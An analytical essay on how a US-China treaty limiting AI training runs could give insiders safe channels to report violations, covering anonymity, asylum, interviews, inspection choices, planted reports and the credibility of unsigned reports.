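In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed reporting channels that could withstand "intense state surveillance". They rated whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and thought one could be ready in less than a year. Surveillance that intense would defeat most of the online channels that companies and regulators use today.

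Baker and colleagues explain that ordinary web encryption protects a message on its way between two computers, and that Tor, a network that relays internet traffic through several computers, hides who is talking to whom. Neither stops the state from reading the engineer's report as she types it if a camera is filming her screen or the state has already broken into her laptop. Two-way anonymous contact through a web form has the same weakness.

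Under one proposal, an insider would report in person, in a building secured by the verifier (the side doing the checking, which could be a treaty body or a rival state). If only people with something to report went there, the state under inspection could identify them by watching the door. The agreement would therefore oblige that state to send all the relevant employees at regular intervals, perhaps to an office near their workplace. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not give anyone away. Some arms control researchers of the 1950s and 1960s hoped that compulsory interviews would give informants similar cover.

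Once inside, the engineer would not need to know that anyone had broken the agreement. She could read what her laboratory had declared about her own work and point out any errors. If the laboratory had declared three large jobs on her cluster in March and she remembered four, the verifier would know to investigate that cluster's activity in that month.

The difficulty is to let her read the declaration without showing the laboratory's secrets to the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest a fairly simple arrangement:

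1. The laboratory loads the declaration onto a personal computer.
2. The engineer reads the parts that concern her work. A representative of each side sits in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
3. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if the files change. It can then check that she saw the same declaration that the laboratory submitted elsewhere, without reading it.

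The plan does not suit every workplace. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business each have about 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues would mainly send the most relevant employees. The others could still use Tor if the state was not watching them closely.

Someone must also decide who is relevant, and a state could leave the engineer off its list. The verifier could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff looks normal. An impostor could also report the deception. These checks would probably work better for researchers than for technicians who have never published.

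The verifier checks its visitors' identities, so a report made in conversation during such a visit would be confidential rather than anonymous. That could deter many people, since most of those who wrote to Germany's federal office withheld their names even from their own government.

Baker and colleagues also want to prevent the verifier from using the visits to collect trade secrets. The two sides would agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, and the laboratory could find out from its employees whether the verifier had asked others. This would give the laboratory, and the state behind it, a respectable reason to question everyone who comes back, and an employee who had just reported a breach would have to lie convincingly to her employer.

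### Asylum and a ban on reprisals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of AI far more capable than people. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

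The draft protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned breach, including employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers. It also protects relatives and close associates who are at risk because of the report. The treaty's technical body would run secure, confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and each member state would set up a national channel that works with them.

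An insider could also report directly to another member state. A Chinese engineer who told the American government about a secret training run in China would be a protected whistleblower under the draft, and so would an American who told Beijing. Both governments would normally treat such a person as a spy, so this may be one of the hardest parts of the draft for them to accept.

States would have to prevent reprisals, including dismissal, harassment, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from making a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing her identity without authorisation would break the treaty.

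Making mistreatment a breach of the treaty gives other states formal grounds to object when a government arrests one of its own citizens. This is less likely to deter a government that has already broken the treaty by ordering a secret run, since it has less to lose from a second breach. A government could also charge the engineer with something unrelated, such as tax fraud. The draft's article on whistleblowers has no equivalent of Japan's new rule, which presumes that a dismissal soon after a report was retaliation. To protest, the treaty body might also have to confirm that she was the source.

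All three of these studies by Scher and his colleagues include asylum. Scher suggests extending the guarantee to whistleblowers' families, and the draft treaty adds travel documents and help with secure transit. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a government can take away the passports of staff on a secret project. It is also hard to combine with anonymity, because an engineer who disappears with her family a week before inspectors arrive has more or less revealed that she made the report. Parents or siblings who stay behind may be punished for it.

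Scher would also offer large rewards, set as a share of penalties, as the SEC's are. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report, to discourage false accusations. Neither suggestion settles where the money would come from. The SEC can collect a fine from a company, but a state that has hidden a training run may refuse to pay one, which would leave no money for a reward of 30 per cent.

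### Who sits in on an interview

Interviews can reveal things that people never meant to report. If ten engineers have agreed on a false story, inspectors may notice that the details differ. Scher lists 28 ways of checking restrictions on AI research, grouped by purpose. In his ranking of the methods for finding secret projects, which he based on informal judgement, whistleblowers come first and interviews come fourth, after two kinds of intelligence gathering.

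An interview protects an insider who does want to talk only if nobody from her own side is listening, and the proposals differ on whether to ensure that privacy. Baker and colleagues would let employees speak to the verifier privately, and Scher and Thiergart want interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. In the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, but Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee them to prevent misconduct.

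Such oversight is reasonable because a foreign official alone with a weapons scientist might threaten him or try to recruit him. But the engineer could hardly mention the undeclared run with an official from her own government in the room. A state that wanted to keep its staff quiet would insist on having an official present and could truthfully say the treaty allowed it.

Scher also suggests that world leaders should publicly declare that working on a secret AI project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. As a precedent, he cites the CIA director's 1973 order that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. This partly answers Portnoy's objection that people who receive contradictory instructions usually do nothing, because an engineer could point to the leader's declaration. However, a leader who had secretly approved the project could make the same declaration.

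### What happens after a report

Under the draft treaty, a credible report can lead to a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The state concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

But an inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If consensus means that every member must agree, either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Most advanced AI development takes place in these two countries, so the procedure would be weakest where a secret run is most likely. By contrast, according to Scher, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, although no state has ever used this power.

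The engineer cannot be expected to take such risks for a report that her government can veto, however well the channel hides her name.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how 30 whistleblowers behaved. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by an American campaign group and one by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent up to three hours reading interviews and press reports and recorded 58 facts. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range.

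| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Took place in the United States | 73% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower had a moral motive, among others | at least 87% |

Beri and Baker warn against concluding from these figures that whistleblowers do not much want anonymity, because their lists contain only famous cases, and an identifiable person makes a better news story. Suppose that 500 people report wrongdoing under their own names and another 500 do so anonymously. If one in 50 of the named reporters becomes famous but only one in 250 of the anonymous ones, a list of famous whistleblowers will contain ten named people and two anonymous ones. Only 17 per cent of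 the list sought anonymity, although half of all the reporters did. The much higher share of anonymous reports in company hotline records fits this explanation.

They think stress may be another reason for the low figure, since many of the whistleblowers were very distressed and may not have considered their options calmly. The figure is also imprecise because it represents four people, and the true share among all the cases on the two lists could be between about 4 and 31 per cent.

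Relying on famous cases also distorts the figures on external reporting, because a fraud that a manager stops after an employee reports it doesn't reach the newspapers. In the American survey that Davis Polk summarised, hardly any employees went outside their company first, whereas half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers did. The lists also leave out people who reported without success and people who kept quiet.

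Even without these problems, the sample could not show what insiders in other countries want. Only eight of the 30 cases took place outside the United States, too few to compare countries. An engineer in China or India has different laws, employers and newspapers, any of which could affect her choice of channel.

Six of the cases concerned intelligence agencies. These are the closest to the engineer's case because the secrets belonged to a state. Two of the four people who sought anonymity were Chelsea Manning, who sent documents to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who sent them to the news site The Intercept. Both were identified. Because they were trying to reach the public, their cases do not show whether they would have gone to a foreign inspectorate.

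The shift from internal to external reporting is more believable than the exact percentages because, as Beri and Baker point out, an earlier study that did not select famous cases found the same shift. If the engineer follows this pattern, she will tell her manager first, then perhaps the national authority, and will turn to the treaty body only after both have failed her. By then, several people in her own country will know who raised the matter, so even a perfectly anonymous treaty channel may not be able to conceal her identity.

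At least 47 per cent of the whistleblowers in these cases faced social pressure, at least 43 per cent feared retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act. These are minimum figures because the sources often did not mention such worries.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and pay whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC does, because AI staff may be giving up very well-paid careers. They also suggest an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach. That could help the engineer, who may not know whether the run she found needed declaring. However, the office they propose would be American, with a special US visa to attract foreign whistleblowers, and a rival government would be unlikely to regard it as neutral.

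### Channels that already exist

Some AI employees can already use channels set up for their industry. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 that allows two-way anonymous contact. The office belongs to the European Commission, so a report to it goes outside both the company and the member state. This makes it more like a treaty channel than most national offices are. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret military run would probably fall outside the office's powers.

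California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law. The company must also send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation, so the channel has to let it contact reporters without knowing who they are.

The requirement covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who repairs computing clusters might not qualify, even if she is the only person to notice something wrong. Like any internal channel, this one is of little use if the directors ordered the training run that an employee wants to report.

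An engineer in China might be able to write to the Communist Party's discipline bodies, but they were not designed for AI and answer to the national leadership, which may have approved the run.

The Japanese survey of workers suggested that a channel is useful only to people who know about it. Scher and Beri and Baker both recommend teaching AI staff about the channels open to them. To find out whether this teaching works, someone would need to ask laboratory staff in several countries which channels they know about and which they would trust with their names.

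### American precedents for an international channel

Scher and Thiergart ask how the governments of the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an AI agreement. Yet the evidence about whistleblowers in this literature comes mostly from the United States. Baker and colleagues take their examples of rewards from three American agencies: the SEC, the IRS and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Scher also uses the SEC as his model, and nearly three-quarters of Beri and Baker's cases are American.

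None of these proposals appears to use surveys or records that compare reporting in different countries. This may not matter much for some features, such as optional anonymity and asylum, because people can choose whether to use them.

Other features could work differently from country to country. Baker and colleagues want to encourage reporting through training, hiring practices and public statements by political and industry leaders that whistleblowing is legitimate. Park and Blenkinsopp's survey of South Korean police suggests that social approval matters for external reporting, but the officers expected more approval from family and friends than from supervisors. If the same is true of AI engineers, a speech by the head of their laboratory may do less to encourage reporting than a change in how their family and friends view people who report to foreigners.

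## Designing a treaty channel for insiders from rival states

Before the engineer could report the undeclared run, the states negotiating the treaty would have to decide how many reporting routes to offer her, who receives her report first, whether she must give her name, and who reads what she writes. There is hardly any evidence about people who reported their own state to an international body. Findings from companies and regulators can still guide these decisions, though some apply to state secrets much better than others.

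### One route or several

Suppose that 300 people know of a covert project, about as many as Baker and colleagues counted for GPT-4. If each independently reports with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^300:

| Chance that each person reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.3% | 59% |
| 1% | 95% |

Small changes in people's willingness to report can greatly change the chance of receiving a report. A second route can increase willingness, but only if it appeals to people who wouldn't use the first. Suppose that 150 of the 300 would consider the first route, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of using it, and that the other 150 would never use it. The first route alone gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one report. Adding a second route leaves that chance unchanged if it appeals only to the same 150 people, but raises it to 59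 per cent if each of the other 150 has a 0.3 per cent chance of using it.

Offering different recipients is more likely to attract different people than offering both a web form and a telephone line run by the same office, since both would probably attract people who trust that office. Among the students in South Korea, Turkey and Britain, approval of internal reporting was almost unrelated to approval of external reporting, which suggests that a domestic recipient and an outside one would each attract some people the other would not. But those students were thinking of a domestic regulator, and a foreign inspectorate might attract far fewer people.

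Each extra route also adds another place where a name can leak, and an engineer who reports through two of them may be mistaken for two witnesses.

The formula is too optimistic if everyone on the project shares the same fear. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has frightened everyone into silence, for example by arresting a colleague, and that otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 95 to 50 per cent. It would stay at 50 per cent even if 3,000 people knew the secret. Adding another reporting route would help only if frightened people were still willing to use it.

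People may also stay silent because they assume one of the other 299 will speak. *Towards A Cross-Cultural Model Of Online Whistle-Blowing Systems Use* (Lowry, Rouibah and colleagues, 2012) describes a plan to test this effect, among others, on workers in the United States, China and Kuwait, but it contains no results comparing the three countries.

### The national authority or the treaty body first

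If the government ordered the run, a treaty that made the engineer report to her national authority first would tip off the violator. Officials could then move the chips, rewrite the logs and question the twelve people who could have seen the cluster's records. Scher recommends short-notice inspections partly to guard against tip-offs from domestic sources.

It would also waste time. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so it was often still going on after a few months' delay, but a training run can finish in that time.

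However, some insiders may be willing to tell only their own government. People preferred internal reporting in nearly every survey, and Turkish officials were even more reluctant than company managers to report externally. These surveys did not ask anyone to choose between a national office and an international one, so the number of such insiders is unknown. An engineer who thinks that writing to foreigners is treason might still tell an office in her own capital, which would be enough if the laboratory had deceived the government.

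To see how much each argument matters, suppose that 200 of the 300 insiders would tell only the national authority and 100 would tell only the treaty body, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of reporting. The table gives the chance of a useful report, one that reaches somebody willing to act while the evidence still exists.

| Routes open | Laboratory hid the run from its government | Government ordered the run |
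|---|---|---|
| National authority only | 45% | 0% |
| Treaty body only | 26% | 26% |
| Both | 59% | 14–26% |

The 14 per cent figure is a worst case, in which any report to the national authority lets the government destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. On these numbers, adding the national route gains 33 percentage points if the government is innocent and loses at most 12 if it is guilty, so the route is worth offering if laboratories acting without their governments' knowledge account for more than about a quarter of breaches. The split of 200 and 100 is invented, and a national route would add less in a state whose insiders trust the treaty body more.

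Requiring people to use the national route first is much harder to justify. Some of the 100 who would write only to the treaty body would stay silent, and the rest would have to expose themselves to a possible violator. It is better to let insiders report to either recipient, as the EU's whistleblower directive does with internal and external reporting. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes a similar approach. Each state's law would also have to name the treaty body as a permitted recipient.

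The treaty could also make it harder for a national authority to bury a report. When a report arrives, the authority's system could automatically send the treaty body a cryptographic hash of it, which would not reveal the contents. If the authority had done nothing after 30 days, the engineer could send the treaty body the document itself, and the hash would prove that the authority had received it. Someone reluctant to send secrets abroad might accept this, because nothing readable would leave the country unless her own government failed to act. It would work better against a negligent authority than against one involved in the wrongdoing, because the latter would still have 30 days' warning.

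### Anonymous, confidential or through a lawyer

In every region NAVEX covers, at least half of the reports a typical organisation receives are anonymous. Most reports to Germany's federal office are anonymous too. The people who made these reports mostly risked their jobs, whereas the engineer risks prison, so she has even more reason to withhold her name. These percentages can't predict how many insiders would report anonymously, because hotline users are not a sample of people who hold state secrets. But a treaty body that accepted only signed reports would probably miss many true reports.

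An insider who starts anonymously can also give her name later, for example to claim asylum or a reward, but she can't take it back once she has given it.

Two-way anonymous contact allows the treaty body to question her in the meantime. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, recommends several safeguards for such a system:

- The system chooses the reporter's passphrase, because people tend to pick phrases that are easy to guess or that identify them.
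- The system strips hidden data from any files she attaches. Young mentions an academic reviewer whose identity an author discovered from data stored in a Word document.
- Investigators never ask her to reply at a particular time, so she can choose the safest moment.
- The system deletes messages after a set period so that the server doesn't become a store of secrets worth attacking.

Young's design uses the Tor network. The technique behind Tor began as a way to hide military communications, but at first the military owned all the relaying computers, so anyone could recognise the traffic as military. The developers released the technique to the public so that civilian volunteers would run relays too. A treaty channel has the same problem if only people reporting breaches use it, because connecting to it is then incriminating.

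One solution is to give the channel harmless uses as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest a central body that would take anonymous reports of worrying AI incidents. If the same website also took reports of treaty violations, an engineer whom the police saw using it could say she was reporting a software fault.

A lawyer can negotiate for an insider, but a website can't. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had taken part in the wrongdoing. Scher expects that states might punish banned AI research with prison, so an engineer who worked on a banned training run before she understood what it was would be confessing to a crime by reporting it. Her lawyer could ask the treaty body about immunity before revealing her identity.

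South Korea's proxy reporting shows that reporting through a lawyer is practical where courts respect the lawyer's professional secrecy. It would work poorly in a state that would search the lawyer's office, and an engineer there may be unable to contact a lawyer abroad without the authorities noticing. The treaty should therefore allow insiders to report through a lawyer but also give them a way to report without one.

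### Whether investigators believe an unsigned report

Anonymity is of little use to the engineer if it makes the treaty body ignore her. Young tested whether anonymity makes a report less credible, using 301 people recruited through professional associations, such as those for compliance officers, accountants and fraud examiners. They played an outside consultant to a fictional glass company, where an employee claimed the chief executive wanted him to backdate about $2 million of sales. Each participant read one of ten versions of the employee's exchange with an investigator, then rated the employee's credibility from 0 to 100. The versions differed in whether the employee gave his name, how much he revealed at first and whether he answered when the investigator asked for more.

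| What the employee did | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all the facts, then did not reply | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| Gave all the facts, then replied but added nothing | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Gave half the facts, then the rest when asked | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Gave half the facts, then replied but added nothing | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Gave half the facts, then did not reply | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

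On average, participants rated the anonymous employee about 6.5 points lower than the named one. Young reports a difference of more than 32 points, but that figure is the sum of the five gaps. The average gap is statistically significant but modest. Participants allocated about the same amount to investigating either kind of report, roughly $60,000 of a $100,000 budget.

The experiment was published as *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), which concludes that anonymous reporters were less credible in one-way communication but not significantly less credible in two-way communication. The averages in the table are consistent with this, with a credibility gap of about 11 points when the employee never replied and about 4 points when he did.

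The case for two-way contact is weaker than this suggests. An anonymous employee who supplied the missing facts on request still scored 7.2 points below a named one who did the same. In Young's main test of whether two-way contact closes the gap, the anonymous employee scored about 5.6 points lower, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about 30 people reading each version, a gap of that size could be real without being significant. The experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that an anonymous reporter who leaves out important facts and then goes silent loses credibility. That is a problem for a treaty channel because someone under surveillance may be unable to log in again.

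These participants also had no stake in the answer. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), members of company audit committees judged an allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations. The researchers think anonymity gave these directors an excuse to do nothing. Officials at a national authority who had approved the run, or failed to notice it, would also have reputations to protect. They could easily dismiss an unsigned report, which is another reason to let the engineer write to the treaty body directly.

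### How much one report proves

Even an honest and careful treaty body should not assume that a report is true. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is breaking the treaty in a given year. If it is, and 300 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a true report is 26 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of a false report is 10 per cent, whether or not there is a breach.

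In 1,000 such years, 50 would have a breach. The chance of at least one report in each of those is 1 − 0.74 × 0.90, or about 33 per cent, so about 17 of them would have a report. Of the 950 years without a breach, 95 would have a false report. About 17 of the 112 years with reports would therefore have a breach, so a report raises the probability of a breach from 5 to about 15 per cent, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

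Silence is weak evidence too. If no report arrives, the probability of a breach falls only from 5 to just under 4 per cent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Probability of a breach after a report |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The chance of a true report rises from 26% to 95% | 33% |
| The office screens out half of the false reports | 24% |
| The office screens out nine-tenths of the false reports | 58% |
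| The chance of a false report rises from 10% to 50% | 6% |

Good screening makes each report far more convincing, while more breaches are caught when insiders are more willing to report. If the chance that a breach is reported rose to 95 per cent, about 48 of the 50 years with a breach would produce a report, instead of 17. A treaty body needs both good screening and willing insiders, and a rule against anonymous reports would improve screening but make insiders less willing to report.

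### Planted reports

The last row of the table could describe a rival state that plants false reports to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratories or to cause a political quarrel. A state could also plant easily disproved reports about itself, so that inspectors are less inclined to believe a true one later. Company hotlines are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because employees who file false reports out of a grudge rarely have an intelligence service's help.

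Two-way contact is better at screening out careless liars than professional ones. Investigators could ask the engineer for details that an outsider is unlikely to know, such as the date of a cooling failure, and check the answers against power records. A crank would probably get these details wrong. An intelligence service could prepare its answers, and they might be correct if it had a spy in the laboratory.

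Paying rewards only after independent confirmation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, discourages people who would lie for money, but it doesn't discourage governments. A more useful defence against governments is to limit what a planted report can achieve. The treaty body could start with checks that don't burden the accused state, such as comparing its declarations with satellite images, and ask to enter a building only if those checks support the report. It could also keep the first checks secret, so that a rival couldn't cause a public quarrel just by sending a false report.

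Member states' intelligence agencies would probably have to do some of this checking. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. But an intelligence agency that wrote a false report could also confirm it, so confirmation should come from a state that would not benefit from the accusation.

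### When an inspection exposes the reporter

Suppose the treaty body believes the engineer and sends inspectors to her cluster the following week. It keeps her name secret, but the government can see where the inspectors went and knows that twelve people had access to the records. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies how to choose inspection sites so that the choice reveals little about whether any particular report exists.

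They address this by making the selection partly random. They limit how much one report can change the probability of any pattern of inspections, and call the limit δ. If δ is 0.1, a government that would otherwise have even odds of guessing whether a report exists can guess correctly at most 55 per cent of the time, even if it knows exactly how the selection works. The limit applies to each report, so it triples if the engineer sends three.

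Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, choosing a site at random most of the time and otherwise inspecting the one with the most reports, is barely better than choosing at random every time. With 20 sites, random choice misses the most-reported one 95 per cent of the time. At a δ of 0.1, the obvious method misses it at least 85 per cent of the time.

They propose keeping a running count of reports for each site, adding random noise to the counts and inspecting the site with the highest noisy count. In their simulations this does much better, and it works best when one site attracts many more reports than any other. But a covert project might produce only one report. If δ is 0.1, that report can by definition raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points. The treaty body therefore can't promise the engineer this much deniability and also act reliably on her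 report alone.

A treaty body can avoid exposing an insider by inspecting every declared data centre often, whether or not anyone has reported it. A visit then reveals nothing about her, and her report only affects what inspectors look at once inside. They would also have to ask for the records of several clusters, since asking only for her cluster's records would give her away. This approach doesn't protect an insider who reports a secret data centre, because nobody would believe that inspectors had turned up there by chance.

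### Interviewing all the relevant staff

Routine interviews hide a reporter just as routine inspections hide a report, because attending doesn't single anyone out when everyone has to attend. A round of half-hour interviews with all 300 relevant employees would take one interviewer 150 hours, or about four working weeks.

Interviews could also reach people who would never look for a channel. Many Japanese workers who would not report a serious breach said they didn't know whom to tell, and an interview would solve that problem. It wouldn't remove fear or loyalty, but it would give an undecided engineer a chance to speak privately without having to arrange it.

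For this to work, the host state would have to supply a complete staff list, keep its officials out of the room, change any secrecy laws that stop staff from discussing breaches, and not interrogate people afterwards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides some precedent, because it gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, according to Scher. But that right does not necessarily allow inspectors to interview staff alone.

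The ban on interrogation would be the hardest to enforce. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency already require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. A security service could use one to ask each returning engineer whether she had reported anything. Even an unreliable test might frighten her into silence. Because every engineer would expect the same question, the same fear could deter them all, even if many were in a position to report.

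Nor do the other 288 interviews protect her if inspectors act on a fact that only twelve people knew.

Scher also suggests placing full-time auditors inside the most important AI organisations, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Staff would see the auditors every day, so a short conversation with one would attract less attention than a special appointment. But a government that would not let foreigners question its engineers even briefly is unlikely to let them work on site permanently.

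### Who reads the report, and in which language

A recipient from the engineer's own country would understand her language and perhaps her work, but might have relatives there whom the government could threaten. A recipient from a rival country might pass her message to that country's intelligence service. She should therefore be able to choose the nationalities of the people who may read her report, and to exclude people from her own country.

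Young recommends teams of at least three investigators and suggests encrypting reports so that nobody can open one until the whole team has logged in. This prevents one dishonest official from reading reports alone. In a treaty body, it would also let an official from the accused state block a report by refusing to log in. The body could avoid that by letting any two of three officials from different countries open a report, as long as at most one of the three came from the accused state or its allies.

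There is little evidence about which recipients people in different countries would trust. Lowry and colleagues expected people with more collectivist and hierarchical values to see greater risk in reporting but also to trust the recipient and the reporting system more. Even if both are true, they would have opposite effects on reporting, so they don't show who would be more likely to report. Trust in a workplace reporting system also may not extend to foreign officials.

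The treaty body should offer the reporting form in the official languages of every member state, and have native speakers write it rather than translate it from English. The form should describe the act, such as telling inspectors about an undeclared training run, and avoid the label "whistleblower", because the nearest word in another language may mean "informer". The treaty body could test the wording first on engineers from those states who live abroad.

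The office also needs its own translators or translation software, since an outside service could leak the text. Young suggests using software to look for signs of deception in messages. This software would need separate testing in each language, because it might otherwise mistake an engineer's careful writing in her second language for deception.
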